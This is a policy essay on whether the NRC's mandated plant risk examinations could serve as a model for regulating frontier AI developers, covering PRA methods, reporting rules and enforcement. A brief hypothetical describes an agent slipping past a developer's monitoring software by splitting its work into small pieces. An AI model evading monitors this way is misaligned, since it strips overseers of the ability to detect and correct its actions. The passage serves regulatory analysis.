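# Adapting mandated nuclear plant risk studies to frontier AI developers

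## What nuclear plant operators had to examine and report

In 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, asked every reactor operator in the country to study its plant's risk of severe accidents. This study was called the Individual Plant Examination (IPE). Each operator searched for ways equipment faults and human errors could damage the reactor core, estimated how often that would happen, and reported the results and any changes it planned to make. The NRC reviewed the studies and later published a synthesis. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write their own risk assessments. Whether a regulator could organise those assessments in the same way depends first on what the operators had to do and why the NRC asked.

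### From the Reactor Safety Study to the 1988 letter

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors and judged their safety largely without probabilities. Designers showed that a plant could cope with each accident that experts considered credible, such as the rupture of a main coolant pipe. Bartel (2016), *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history based on a lecture by the agency's historian and a veteran risk analyst, recounts early attempts to improve on this approach. In 1957, an AEC report described alarming consequences for a worst-case accident, but the AEC had no method for estimating the likelihood of one, and some of the experts consulted refused to give a number. A 1965 update predicted worse consequences because reactors had grown, and the AEC never published it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the agency refused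 and promised a new study.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led that study with a team of more than 50 people. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear reactors. The analysts listed accident sequences, gave each one a probability and added up the results. The executive summary compared the danger from reactors with that from hurricanes and plane crashes, and the reactors compared favorably. Members of Congress complained that the summary gave a false impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Hal Lewis to check the work. In September 1978 they endorsed the method but found that the team had understated its uncertainties and that the summary claimed far more than a study of two reactors could support. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement"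 of the summary and conceded that the study's original peer review had been inadequate.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in the cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise that they were losing coolant, and they shut down pumps that the core needed. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks of this kind mattered more than the giant pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the study regained its reputation because it had anticipated such weaknesses. That is fair, but Bartel notes that although the analysts had identified the right class of accident,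 they had not foreseen that operators would misread an instrument and turn off the pumps. The reactor was also of a different make from the one they had modelled.

The industry launched its own research programme on severe accidents in 1981, partly to head off new rules, and concluded by 1984 that such accidents were extremely unlikely. In an August 1985 policy statement, the Commission similarly concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" to the public and that there was no present basis for immediate new requirements. But risk studies of individual plants kept finding weaknesses that were specific to one site and often cheap to repair, so the Commission wanted every operator to examine its plant for them.

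The request went out on 23 November 1988 as Generic Letter 88-20, the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), under a regulation that obliges licence holders to supply information. It had four purposes. Each utility was to:

1. develop an appreciation of how severe accidents behave;
2. understand which accident sequences were most likely at its own plant;
3. put better numbers on the overall chance of core damage and of a radioactive release;
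4. reduce those chances, if necessary, by changing hardware and procedures.

The NRC asked utilities to use their own engineers as far as possible, rather than hand the job to consultants, so that staff would learn from the work and the findings would pass into procedures and training. It gave them three years and estimated the work at 8,100 person-hours per response. When utilities objected that this was too low, NRC staff conceded that a company new to the method might need more than twice as much.

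Decay heat illustrates why the NRC had every plant examined instead of studying a few and ordering the same repairs everywhere. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the NRC had not settled whether plants could remove it reliably. The agency considered requiring a dedicated heat-removal system at every plant but judged that the cost would outweigh the benefit. Earlier staff analysis indicated that the weaknesses differed from site to site, so the NRC added the question to the examinations and left each operator to find the weaknesses at its own plant.

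### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The letter allowed other systematic methods, but every owner chose to perform a PRA, according to *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000). Lochbaum was a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He severely criticized how the industry used these studies, but his account of how they work is one of the plainest available.

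An analyst begins with a starting event, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and draws an event tree. The tree runs from left to right through yes-or-no questions about the safeguards. For a small pipe break in a boiling water reactor, the first question is whether the reactor shuts down. If it does, the next is whether the high-pressure injection system can replace the water escaping through the break. Further questions cover the remaining ways of getting water to the core and removing heat. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence, and its end state for this purpose is either an intact core or a damaged one.

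The analyst estimates the probability of each branch with a second diagram, called a fault tree. (Lochbaum uses that name for both diagrams.) A fault tree starts from a single failure, such as the injection system delivering no water, and traces back to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it. The system might fail if a valve sticks or if both of its pumps break down. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of faults that must occur together, provided they are independent, and roughly adds the probabilities of rare faults when any one of them would be enough. The probabilities of the smallest faults come mostly from operating records of how often pumps, batteries, breakers and diesel generators fail. Engineers adopted the technique from the aerospace industry in the 1960s.

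The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its starting event multiplied by the probability of each failure that follows. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences, across all the event trees, that end in a damaged core. Lochbaum gives the example of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which means five accidents in 100,000 reactor-years, or one in 20,000. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core damage accident once every 200 years on average.

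That total completes what the NRC calls a Level I assessment. Level II covers how the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, might fail after the core is damaged, and what radioactive material would escape. Level III covers the material's effects on people's health beyond the site boundary, which requires data on weather patterns and where people live nearby.

The plant examinations stopped short of Level III, which estimates harm to the public. In *Individual Plant Examination*, the NRC's August 1989 guidance on writing up the studies, the agency's staff explained that attention should go to things an operator could control, and that an overall figure for public harm would do little to make a large release less likely. Lochbaum objects that risk is probability combined with consequence, so most of these documents were not risk assessments. Both points stand because they concern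 different uses. An engineer can look for a weak valve without estimating public harm, but that estimate is needed to decide whether a plant is safe enough for its neighbours.

### Safeguards that fail together

A small invented example shows both the power of the arithmetic and its main trap. Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. Two backup systems stand ready, either of which could cool the core alone, and each fails once in 100 demands. Core damage requires the starting event and both failures:

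0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or 1 in 100,000.

Analysts can calculate this figure without waiting 100,000 years. Failures of a single system are common enough to count, so analysts can estimate how often each system fails and multiply the estimates. But the calculation assumes that the two backups fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely.

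Now suppose that both backups draw on the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000 demands, and that these power failures account for a tenth of the failures of each system. Anyone testing either backup alone would still record one failure in 100. The chance of losing both has changed completely, however. Both stop whenever the power does, with probability 0.001. The chance that power stays on and both happen to fail for separate reasons adds only about 0.00008. Multiplying the sum by the starting frequency gives

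0.1 × 0.00108 = 0.000108 a year, or about 1 in 9,250,

which is nearly eleven times the first estimate. Nor would more equipment of the same sort help much. On the assumption of independence, a third backup lowers the frequency to 1 in 10 million. If the third backup runs off the same supply, the frequency falls only to about 1 in 10,000.

A common-cause failure is a dependent failure in which one cause disables several components at once. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that break down because of the same poor maintenance. In the 1960s, an AEC contractor that neglected such causes put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would run on average for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC recognised that the number was absurd and later attributed it to the difficulty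 of estimating common-cause accidents.

An analyst can include a shared power supply in the fault trees only if someone has noticed it, so the NRC told operators in its guidance to submit a dependency matrix, a table of which safeguards rely on which supporting systems. Other shared causes, such as bad maintenance, are harder to include. Analysts commonly allow for them with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable identical components, which is one tenth in the invented example. One commenter on the draft guidance warned that the published beta factors would "dominate all the answers". The shared cause contributes more than 90 per cent of the total in the example, and such dominance may reflect the real plants as much as a defect of the method. The NRC staff admitted that data on common causes were "sparse" but told analysts that they could not leave these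 causes out.

In a station blackout, a plant loses electricity from the grid and then from its emergency generators, so many safeguards that share that supply stop together. *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs* (Taylor, 1996), a progress report to the Commission from its chief of operations, describes what follows in one family of boiling water reactors. Steam-driven pumps can still push water into the core, but their controls need batteries. When the batteries run out, cooling ends unless power has returned or the plant has another pump. Operators estimated that this would take from two hours at the Brunswick plant to fourteen at Pilgrim. The analysts at the Susquehanna plant had excluded common-cause failures of the diesel generators, which made the generators look more reliable. A reviewer who saw only the final number could have concluded that the generators themselves were better.

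### A search for cheap fixes, without a pass mark

In the letter, the NRC asked for "systematic examinations" that would find weaknesses with inexpensive remedies, but it set no core damage frequency above which a plant would fail. The later guidance did contain numerical thresholds. An operator had to report, for instance, any sequence of system failures that contributed at least one in ten million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency. But the NRC staff stressed that these thresholds determined only what operators had to report, not what counted as a vulnerability. Each operator decided whether it had found a vulnerability, explained its criterion, and decided whether to act. If it rejected every remedy as too expensive, it had to explain how it had looked for cheaper ones.

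Under the NRC letter, a plant found to violate existing regulations would have to comply, and cost could affect only the choice of remedy. For an improvement beyond the regulations, the NRC had to show that the added protection was substantial and worth the money. Otherwise, it would not suggest any changes. The NRC also expected the studies to help confirm that plants met its safety goals, which limit the added risk of death to people living nearby. As Taylor pointed out, however, operators had not been asked for health effects, so most of their results could be compared with the goals only indirectly.

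Because the studies had no pass mark, engineers had less reason to understate the risk, and the NRC wanted candour about weaknesses more than it wanted a ranking. The drawback was loose control over quality. Lochbaum complains that the NRC required probability calculations without setting minimum standards for them, and that near-identical plants therefore reported very different figures.

The letter's design did not stop people from finding other uses for the risk estimates, and the letter itself promoted some. An operator with a PRA could use it to justify changes to its operating limits, or to argue that a safety issue raised at other plants did not apply to its own. Lochbaum charged that by 2000 the NRC was approving cuts in the testing and inspection of safety equipment based on such assessments. An operator seeking such approval has a reason to want a low figure, even if the scheme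 began without a pass mark. A regulator that borrows the plant examination for another industry would therefore need to decide early what else the estimates may be used for.

The first round covered only accidents that begin inside the plant's own systems, including those caused by internal flooding. The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (28 June 1991) extended the request to earthquakes, internal fires, high winds and tornadoes, external floods, and accidents in transport or at nearby facilities. A fire inside the building counts as external here because it starts outside the systems it disables. Fire can also cause dependent failures, as happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a seven-hour fire affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety.

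For this second round, the NRC changed the third of its four purposes so that operators needed only a "qualitative" understanding of the chance of core damage, not a more quantitative one. For earthquakes, most operators could use a margin method instead of calculating probabilities. Engineers estimated how strong a shock the plant could very probably withstand and compared it with a reference earthquake. The reference level was again a trigger for reporting, not a test of adequacy. The NRC described the key outcome as knowledge and the improvements that came from it. The regulator therefore accepted examinations that produced no accident frequency for some hazards, even in an industry with decades of operating records. That precedent matters for frontier AI, where accident frequencies are much harder to estimate.

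### Which parts an AI scheme would need

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but its subject is liability and corporate governance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes carrying over PRA in general. Neither proposes adapting the plant examination itself, in which a regulator requires every operator to study its own facility and then reads the studies together. A limited search of research preprints found no such proposal, but the search did not cover news or the wider web, so one may exist.

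A company can carry out a PRA for its own purposes and show it to nobody. The NRC built arrangements around the technique that involved companies, the agency and the public, and four of them might transfer to AI. The first is a common scope, so that every operator answers the same questions and readers can compare the answers. The second is the perspectives report, the regulator's published synthesis of all the studies, which for the plant examinations was NUREG-1560. The third is the right to intervene in American reactor licensing, which lets an outside party admitted to a proceeding contest specified points before a decision. The fourth is a separate NRC programme that checked theory against experience by examining precursors, real events that had removed some of the protection against a severe accident without causing one.

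Two obstacles stand in the way of any such transfer. The first is that PRA depends on reliability data, and frontier developers have nothing like the nuclear industry's long records of component failures. Nobody can yet say that an AI safeguard fails once in 100 demands as confidently as an engineer can say it of a diesel generator, especially when attackers adapt to the safeguard. The second is the lack of shared designs. Reactors are built in groups with similar designs, and an operator with too few failures of its own to count could use generic data, or adapt a similar plant's fault trees, as the NRC guidance allowed. AI developers build different models with different safeguards and replace them within months, so a failure rate measured at one company may not hold at another, or even at the same company a year later.

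## Choosing the legal duty and who it binds

A legislature can order AI developers to write risk studies even though failure data are scarce and the developers' models differ. It must decide what form the order takes, which companies it covers and what happens to a company that ignores it. In 1988 the NRC could do all of this with a letter, because every operator already held a licence from the agency.

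### A request backed by the licence

The NRC's letter "requested" that operators examine their plants, but an operator that ignored it would have breached its licence. The letter rested on section 50.54(f) of the agency's regulations. The NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* explains that this paragraph is a condition of every reactor's operating licence. It obliges the operator to submit written statements under oath or affirmation whenever the Commission asks, so that the Commission can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence.

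Read strictly, the paragraph requires statements but not research. That probably mattered little, because an operator without a study would have had to admit it under oath to the agency that could close its plant. According to the NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation*, the oath mainly serves to make the signer, usually a senior officer, more aware of the legal obligation to tell the truth.

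Before the NRC sends a request, it must write down its reasons and show that the safety issue justifies the burden, unless it is only checking that a plant complies with its existing licence. Staff prepare the justification, and the agency's chief of operations or a designee must approve it. The NRC kept the same power to request information when it wrote Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules, as the eCFR's *§ 53.1580 Information requests* shows.

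Each operator had 60 days from receiving the NRC's final guidance, which came out nine months after the letter, to submit a plan that named its method and set milestones. The three-year deadline for results was flexible. An operator that already had a suitable risk assessment could use it, but had to certify that it matched the plant's current design and submit it sooner. An operator planning a new Level II or Level III assessment could ask for more time. The NRC's estimate of 8,100 person-hours is about four years' work for one full-time engineer.

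The early plan is worth copying because it lets a regulator object to a developer's method before the company has put work into the wrong analysis.

### What the NRC could order afterwards

The letter set out three possible outcomes: a compulsory repair where a plant broke the rules, an improvement beyond the rules where the benefit justified the cost, and otherwise no action unless significant new safety information appeared. The cost test comes from the backfit rule. A backfit is a change to an approved plant, or to its procedures or organisation, that results from a new or altered NRC requirement. Under the current federal code (eCFR, *§ 50.109 Backfitting*), the Commission may impose one only if it would substantially increase overall protection and its direct and indirect costs are justified. The analysis may cover the change in risk to the public, worker exposure, installation costs,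 lost operating time and any new hazard from added complexity.

The test does not apply when a change is needed to make a plant comply with its licence, NRC rules or the operator's written commitments. It also does not apply when the change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum that the Atomic Energy Act requires, or when the Commission redefines that minimum. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* summarises a court ruling that the agency may not consider economic cost when it sets the minimum.

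This arrangement made it hard for the NRC to act on most of the plant examinations' findings. The Commission had already judged existing plants safe enough, so a weakness that broke no rule would normally have to pass the cost test before the NRC could compel a repair. The test also required evidence of the change in risk to the public. The operators had not supplied this, because their examinations stopped before estimating public harm, so someone still had to make that estimate.

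An AI regulator under the same rule would do worse because it would often also lack a credible accident frequency, so it could seldom prove that a new safeguard was worth its cost. The exemption for written commitments is a more useful model. Under it, a regulator can hold a developer to a safeguard promised in the developer's own safety policy without a new cost-benefit analysis, although the developer may respond by promising less.

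### The same power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. The NRC made another request under section 50.54(f) on 12 March 2012 (NRC, 2012). The letters went to 104 operating reactors, two resuming licensing and four under construction, according to the NRC's *Final supporting statement for 50-54(f)*.

The wording was firmer this time, with operators "required" to respond in the version of the NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* that the agency filed for clearance. The agency also had the backing of a December 2011 law in which Congress ordered it to make operators re-evaluate earthquakes, floods and other external hazards. Each operator had to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards with current methods and, if necessary, assess the resulting risk. Engineers also had to walk through the plant looking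 for defects in its protection. The NRC estimated an average of 13,300 hours per response, with up to 5,200 for the earthquake analysis and 4,000 for the flood analysis.

The agency planned to gather the new hazard estimates in Phase 1 and decide in Phase 2 whether to require more protection. The estimates would not themselves change the conditions a plant was legally required to withstand. On 9 March, alongside the information request, the NRC (2012) announced three immediately effective orders for measures too urgent to wait for Phase 2. They covered emergency equipment, instruments in spent-fuel pools and vents at certain boiling water reactors.

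Phase 1 was slow. Power Magazine reports that plants in the central and eastern United States had 18 months to submit their hazard reports, and western plants had three years. In 2014 and 2015 the NRC told 33 plants to carry out full seismic risk assessments because the new estimates exceeded what their designs allowed for. The last of these assessments were due in December 2019, more than seven and a half years after the letters went out. An AI developer will have replaced its models many times in that period.

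The Commission then split over Phase 2. NRC staff had drafted a general rule that would have made operators address the re-evaluated hazards, but in 2019 three commissioners voted to remove that requirement. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), the majority relied on the existing 50.54(f) process to secure any action needed at individual plants. Two commissioners objected, and one of them, Burns, said the change would "significantly weaken" the agency's most lasting response to the disaster (Exchange Monitor, *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*).

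The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* gives the critics' evidence. About two-thirds of American plants had found flood hazards beyond their original designs. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate for intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the level its designers had considered. The 2012 orders had added portable equipment and the NRC could still act plant by plant, so these figures do not show that the plants were defenceless. NEI's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, from the industry's trade body, puts total spending on post-Fukushima measures at more than $4 billion. But the NRC had obtained the studies through its power to demand information, which did not settle who had to act on them. A legislature designing an AI scheme can avoid some of that dispute by stating in advance which findings oblige a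 company to act.

### What AI developers already have to report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* is the most developed American law in force. It applies to any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crime committed by an AI system acting autonomously, or loss of control.

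A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*). Larger developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). They must also assess risks from models used only internally. They send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (California Legislature, legislative analysis).

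New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar plan. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and requires the company to assess and reduce that risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice gives the details, which include a report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that do not sign.

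Two voluntary arrangements exist alongside these laws. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and leading technology firms had signed a White House accord on policing their own AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separately promises regular Risk Reports under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026.

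| Instrument | Who is covered | What they assess | Who receives it | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk from released models and, for large developers, internal use | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Before a new or substantially modified model; normally every three months for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
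| New York RAISE Act | Chiefly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, under a published safety framework | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks in the EU | The AI Office | Under the Code, normally by the time a model enters the EU market, then in updates | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
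| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | No statutory deadline | None |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | Catastrophic risks from its models, and its safeguards | The public | Every three to six months | None under the policy |

The American entries may change soon. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined changes that would preserve stronger state laws (Broadband Breakfast,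 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### A standing rule and a power to ask for more

The plant examination was a one-time exercise. That suited reactors, which stay in service for decades, but a single study of an AI developer would be out of date within a year. Recurring reports need a rule for when they are due, and California's law offers one, because its duty applies again each time a company deploys a new model.

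A fixed rule also has a weakness, because its drafters have to guess which questions will matter. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, points out that an agency must consult the public and give reasons each time it changes a binding requirement. This process protects companies from arbitrary demands and the agency from capture by the firms it regulates, but it takes time.

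An information power lets a regulator ask new questions without changing the duty to answer. If one company discovered that its monitoring software failed whenever an agent split its work into small pieces, the regulator could, within weeks, ask every other developer whether its monitor had the same fault. The EU comes closest to having both standing duties and an information power. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and further information from a model's provider, and companies face fines for misleading answers. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose. The NRC's rule goes further by requiring the agency to weigh the burden of answering against the safety issue, and an AI regulator should have to do the same. Otherwise, developers would have a fair reason to resist a power to ask anything at any time.

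The better design is a rule that requires a basic study at regular intervals, along with a power for the regulator to demand answers on specific points. The rule alone is too slow, but without it, regular reporting would depend on the regulator being attentive and brave enough to demand it.

### The company or the model

A reactor is an obvious unit to study because it stands in one place under its own licence. But the plant examinations' boundaries proved too narrow in one respect, because several reactors may share a site and one flood can threaten all of them. An analyst who looks at one reactor at a time can count the same spare pump as available to every reactor on the site. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered operators to obtain enough emergency equipment to support all the reactors on a site at once, and asked whether they had enough staff for such an event.

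Studying one AI model at a time risks the same error. A developer may rely on one security team, one set of access controls and one monitoring system for all its models. If a stolen password defeats the access controls, it may expose every model. Reports filed model by model could each describe the controls accurately and still miss this shared weakness. They could also miss models that the company uses internally and never releases, so California's separate duty on internal use is valuable.

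A company-wide report can obscure the dangers of a new model in a general account of good practice. Each company should therefore produce a company-wide study, with a supplement for each major model. The study would cover shared safeguards and internal use, and the supplement would explain what the new model can do and which earlier conclusions no longer hold.

The threshold for inclusion is harder to settle. It is clear whether a company operates a reactor, but computing operations are only a proxy for danger, and a cheaply trained model may be more capable than an expensive one. Khan adds that audits and tests could burden a start-up just as it tries to reach the frontier. California's two levels reduce this problem by reserving the heavier duties for companies with large revenues. But a small company with a very dangerous model would escape those duties, so a regulator should be able to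 bring it into the full scheme by a reasoned decision.

### What could replace the licence

No American law in the table requires a developer to hold a licence before it trains or releases a model. The duty to report therefore has to be enforced in another way, and fines are a weak way to do it if they are small. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent would be $600 million. A company might rationally pay the California fine to protect a valuable secret, but it would be much less likely to pay the EU one.

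The EU also has a remedy closer to the NRC's, since Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state laws. The leading developers disagree on whether the government should have that power. As Khan explains, OpenAI proposed a compulsory federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not stop a release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

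A regulator does not need to approve a developer's risk study before every release. Reactors kept running while their operators wrote the plant examinations, and the NRC retained the power to act on their licences in response to what it learned. Similarly, an AI regulator could have the power to suspend a model's deployment if the company fails to submit its study, lies in it or refuses to correct a serious weakness. An executive should sign the study under oath, as the operators' senior officers did. These measures would work without a licensing system, although a court would need to review a suspension quickly, since a few weeks off the market could cost a developer more than any fine.

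Voluntary promises cannot replace a legal duty. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's new policy had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company may have had good reasons, but it needed nobody's permission. The NRC had a similar problem after Fukushima, when its own task force called its approach to severe accidents a "patchwork" of requirements and voluntary initiatives. The NRC staff's *Detailed Discussion of Recommended Improvement Activities* proposed a process to ensure that operators carried out their voluntary measures and maintained them over the long term. The staff proposed this even though the NRC already had inspectors and could enforce the terms of plant licences.

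### The case against a mandate

The usual objection to a legal duty to conduct risk studies is its cost. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns that conflicting state requirements weigh most heavily on small businesses. This is a reason to prefer one national duty over many state ones, but not a reason to have no duty. It is a better argument than the association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, which is almost irrelevant to risk studies. As Broadband Breakfast explains, the estimate covers state AI laws in general, consists mostly of extra tax revenue from faster adoption and rests on the association's own assumptions.

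The nuclear estimate is a more direct guide to the burden. At an assumed $200 an hour, 8,100 hours would cost $1.6 million, or about 0.3 per cent of one year's revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold. The NRC staff conceded that the true figure might be twice as high for newcomers, but such a company could afford that too. Repeating the full study every three months, however, would cost about $19 million over three years and occupy some of the people best able to improve the safeguards. Quarterly updates should therefore report what has changed, with a full study at longer intervals.

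Another objection is that searching for speculative safety problems diverts limited resources from known ones, as the NRC staff argued after Fukushima. This objection has some weight for AI, because there is no natural limit to the disasters people can imagine. But it had more weight for the nuclear industry, which had already completed two rounds of examinations. The staff credited those examinations with the first survey of vulnerabilities, and AI developers have no comparable survey.

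The more serious worry is that companies will write studies just to meet the formal requirements. A legal department can fill in every section without the engineers learning anything. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, each company would write its own framework and report, and the annual audit would test only whether the company had followed that framework. Fines for breaking these commitments could make the problem worse by giving developers a reason to write vague ones.

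The second round of nuclear examinations offers evidence for both sides. In its 2012 request, the NRC recalled that almost every operator had reported no earthquake vulnerability, although most had listed "anomalies" or "outliers" that other operators might have called vulnerabilities. Much of this reporting was paperwork, yet 70 per cent of the plants proposed improvements as a result of their earthquake studies, which suggests that engineers had found things worth changing even where the operator reported no vulnerability. Follow-up was poor, and in most cases the plants had not reported to the NRC that they had finished the work.

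A mandate can therefore lead companies to find weaknesses even when it only loosely specifies the form of the study, but it needs a second deadline for the repairs. The law should require each company to report whether it has made the changes it proposed and, if not, why. It should penalize a company for failing to report, making false statements or breaking its commitments, but not for reporting an alarming risk estimate. If the estimate itself could bring a penalty, the people who know most about the weaknesses would have the strongest reason to leave them out of the study.

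## Fixing a common scope and report format

A regulator can compare risk studies only if the studies cover the same questions. The NRC told operators in advance which accidents to study, which methods they could use, which results to submit and which records to keep. It left two important terms for the operators to define. An AI regulator could copy much of this arrangement, but not the NRC's decision to leave sabotage out of the study of external events.

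### What every plant had to examine

The NRC left earthquakes, fires and other external events out of its 1988 request because it had not yet decided which of them to study, hoped to find simpler methods, and already had several other programmes dealing with the same hazards. During the consultation on the draft guidance, one commenter objected that past studies of external events had found weaknesses as striking as those found in studies of internal events. The NRC staff replied that they did not object to the existing methods and that the delay would last only until their plans were firmer. The delay lasted until June 1991, and in the meantime the agency asked operators to keep any data from plant inspections that the later study might need.

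In *Procedural and Submittal Guidance for the Individual Plant Examination of External Events*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues considered eleven kinds of event for that study, including volcanoes and meteorite strikes, and kept five. Each operator also had to confirm that its site had no unusual hazard outside the list. This is a sensible way to write a scope because the fixed list makes the answers comparable and the extra check catches hazards the list omits.

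The scope was also limited to reactors that were running or in hot standby, which means hot and ready to restart. One commenter warned that a reactor at low power or in cold shutdown could also suffer rapid rises in pressure, but the staff had already listed this as a separate safety issue and did not add it to the examinations. Leaks from spent fuel and waste-gas tanks were outside the scope too.

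On the other hand, an operator could not leave an accident out of its study just because its plant complied with the rule on that accident. The NRC staff had learned that a problem thought to be resolved could become significant again at an unusual plant. Similarly, an AI developer that follows its own policy on cyber misuse should still have to study cyber misuse.

The NRC singled out one function, the removal of decay heat, for every plant to examine. Six earlier case studies indicated that the problems were often in support systems, which had fewer spares, less physical separation and more sharing than the main safety equipment. A commenter asked whether operators with finished risk assessments could settle the decay heat question separately, and the staff refused. Another asked what would count as adequate, and the staff referred operators to the case studies without giving a standard.

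Operators could carry out a PRA of at least Level I with a containment analysis, use a shorter method from the industry's own research programme, or propose another systematic method for the staff to approve. The staff rejected the industry method's treatment of the containment. They accepted the rest only with additions, because they believed the original version might find only the weaknesses that earlier risk assessments had already exposed. An AI regulator should expect the same problem when a developer tests each new model against last year's list of dangerous questions.

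### Which accident sequences to report

Even a modest PRA produces far more accident sequences than anyone at the regulator could read. The NRC therefore set five tests in an appendix to the letter, and operators had to report any sequence that met one of them. The 1989 guidance added a second set of tests for operators that described their sequences in more detail. All the frequencies are per reactor-year.

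| What the test measures | Sequences described by failed function | Sequences described by failed system |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to core damage | 1 in 1 million or more | 1 in 10 million or more |
| Share of core damage frequency | 5% or more of the total | Among those that make up the top 95% of the total |
| Failure of the containment | Core damage frequency of 1 in 1 million or more, with a large release | Among those that make up the top 95% of containment failure frequency |
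| Release that bypasses the containment | More than 1 in 10 million | More than 1 in 100 million |
| Judgement | Any other sequence that the operator considers important | The same |

An accident sequence can be described by function, such as the plant losing the ability to remove decay heat, or by system, listing the particular pumps and power supplies that failed. The choice matters because an analyst can make almost any sequence look negligible by splitting it into enough narrower ones.

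Suppose that loss of heat removal would damage the core twice in a million years, which is above the threshold in the middle column. If the analyst splits it into 25 equally likely variants, each would damage the core eight times in 100 million years, which is below even the stricter threshold on the right. The 95 per cent rule mostly prevents such splitting from keeping the risk out of the report, because the variants that make up the bulk of the total must appear however small each one is. The NRC limited the list to the 100 most significant sequences to keep the report readable.

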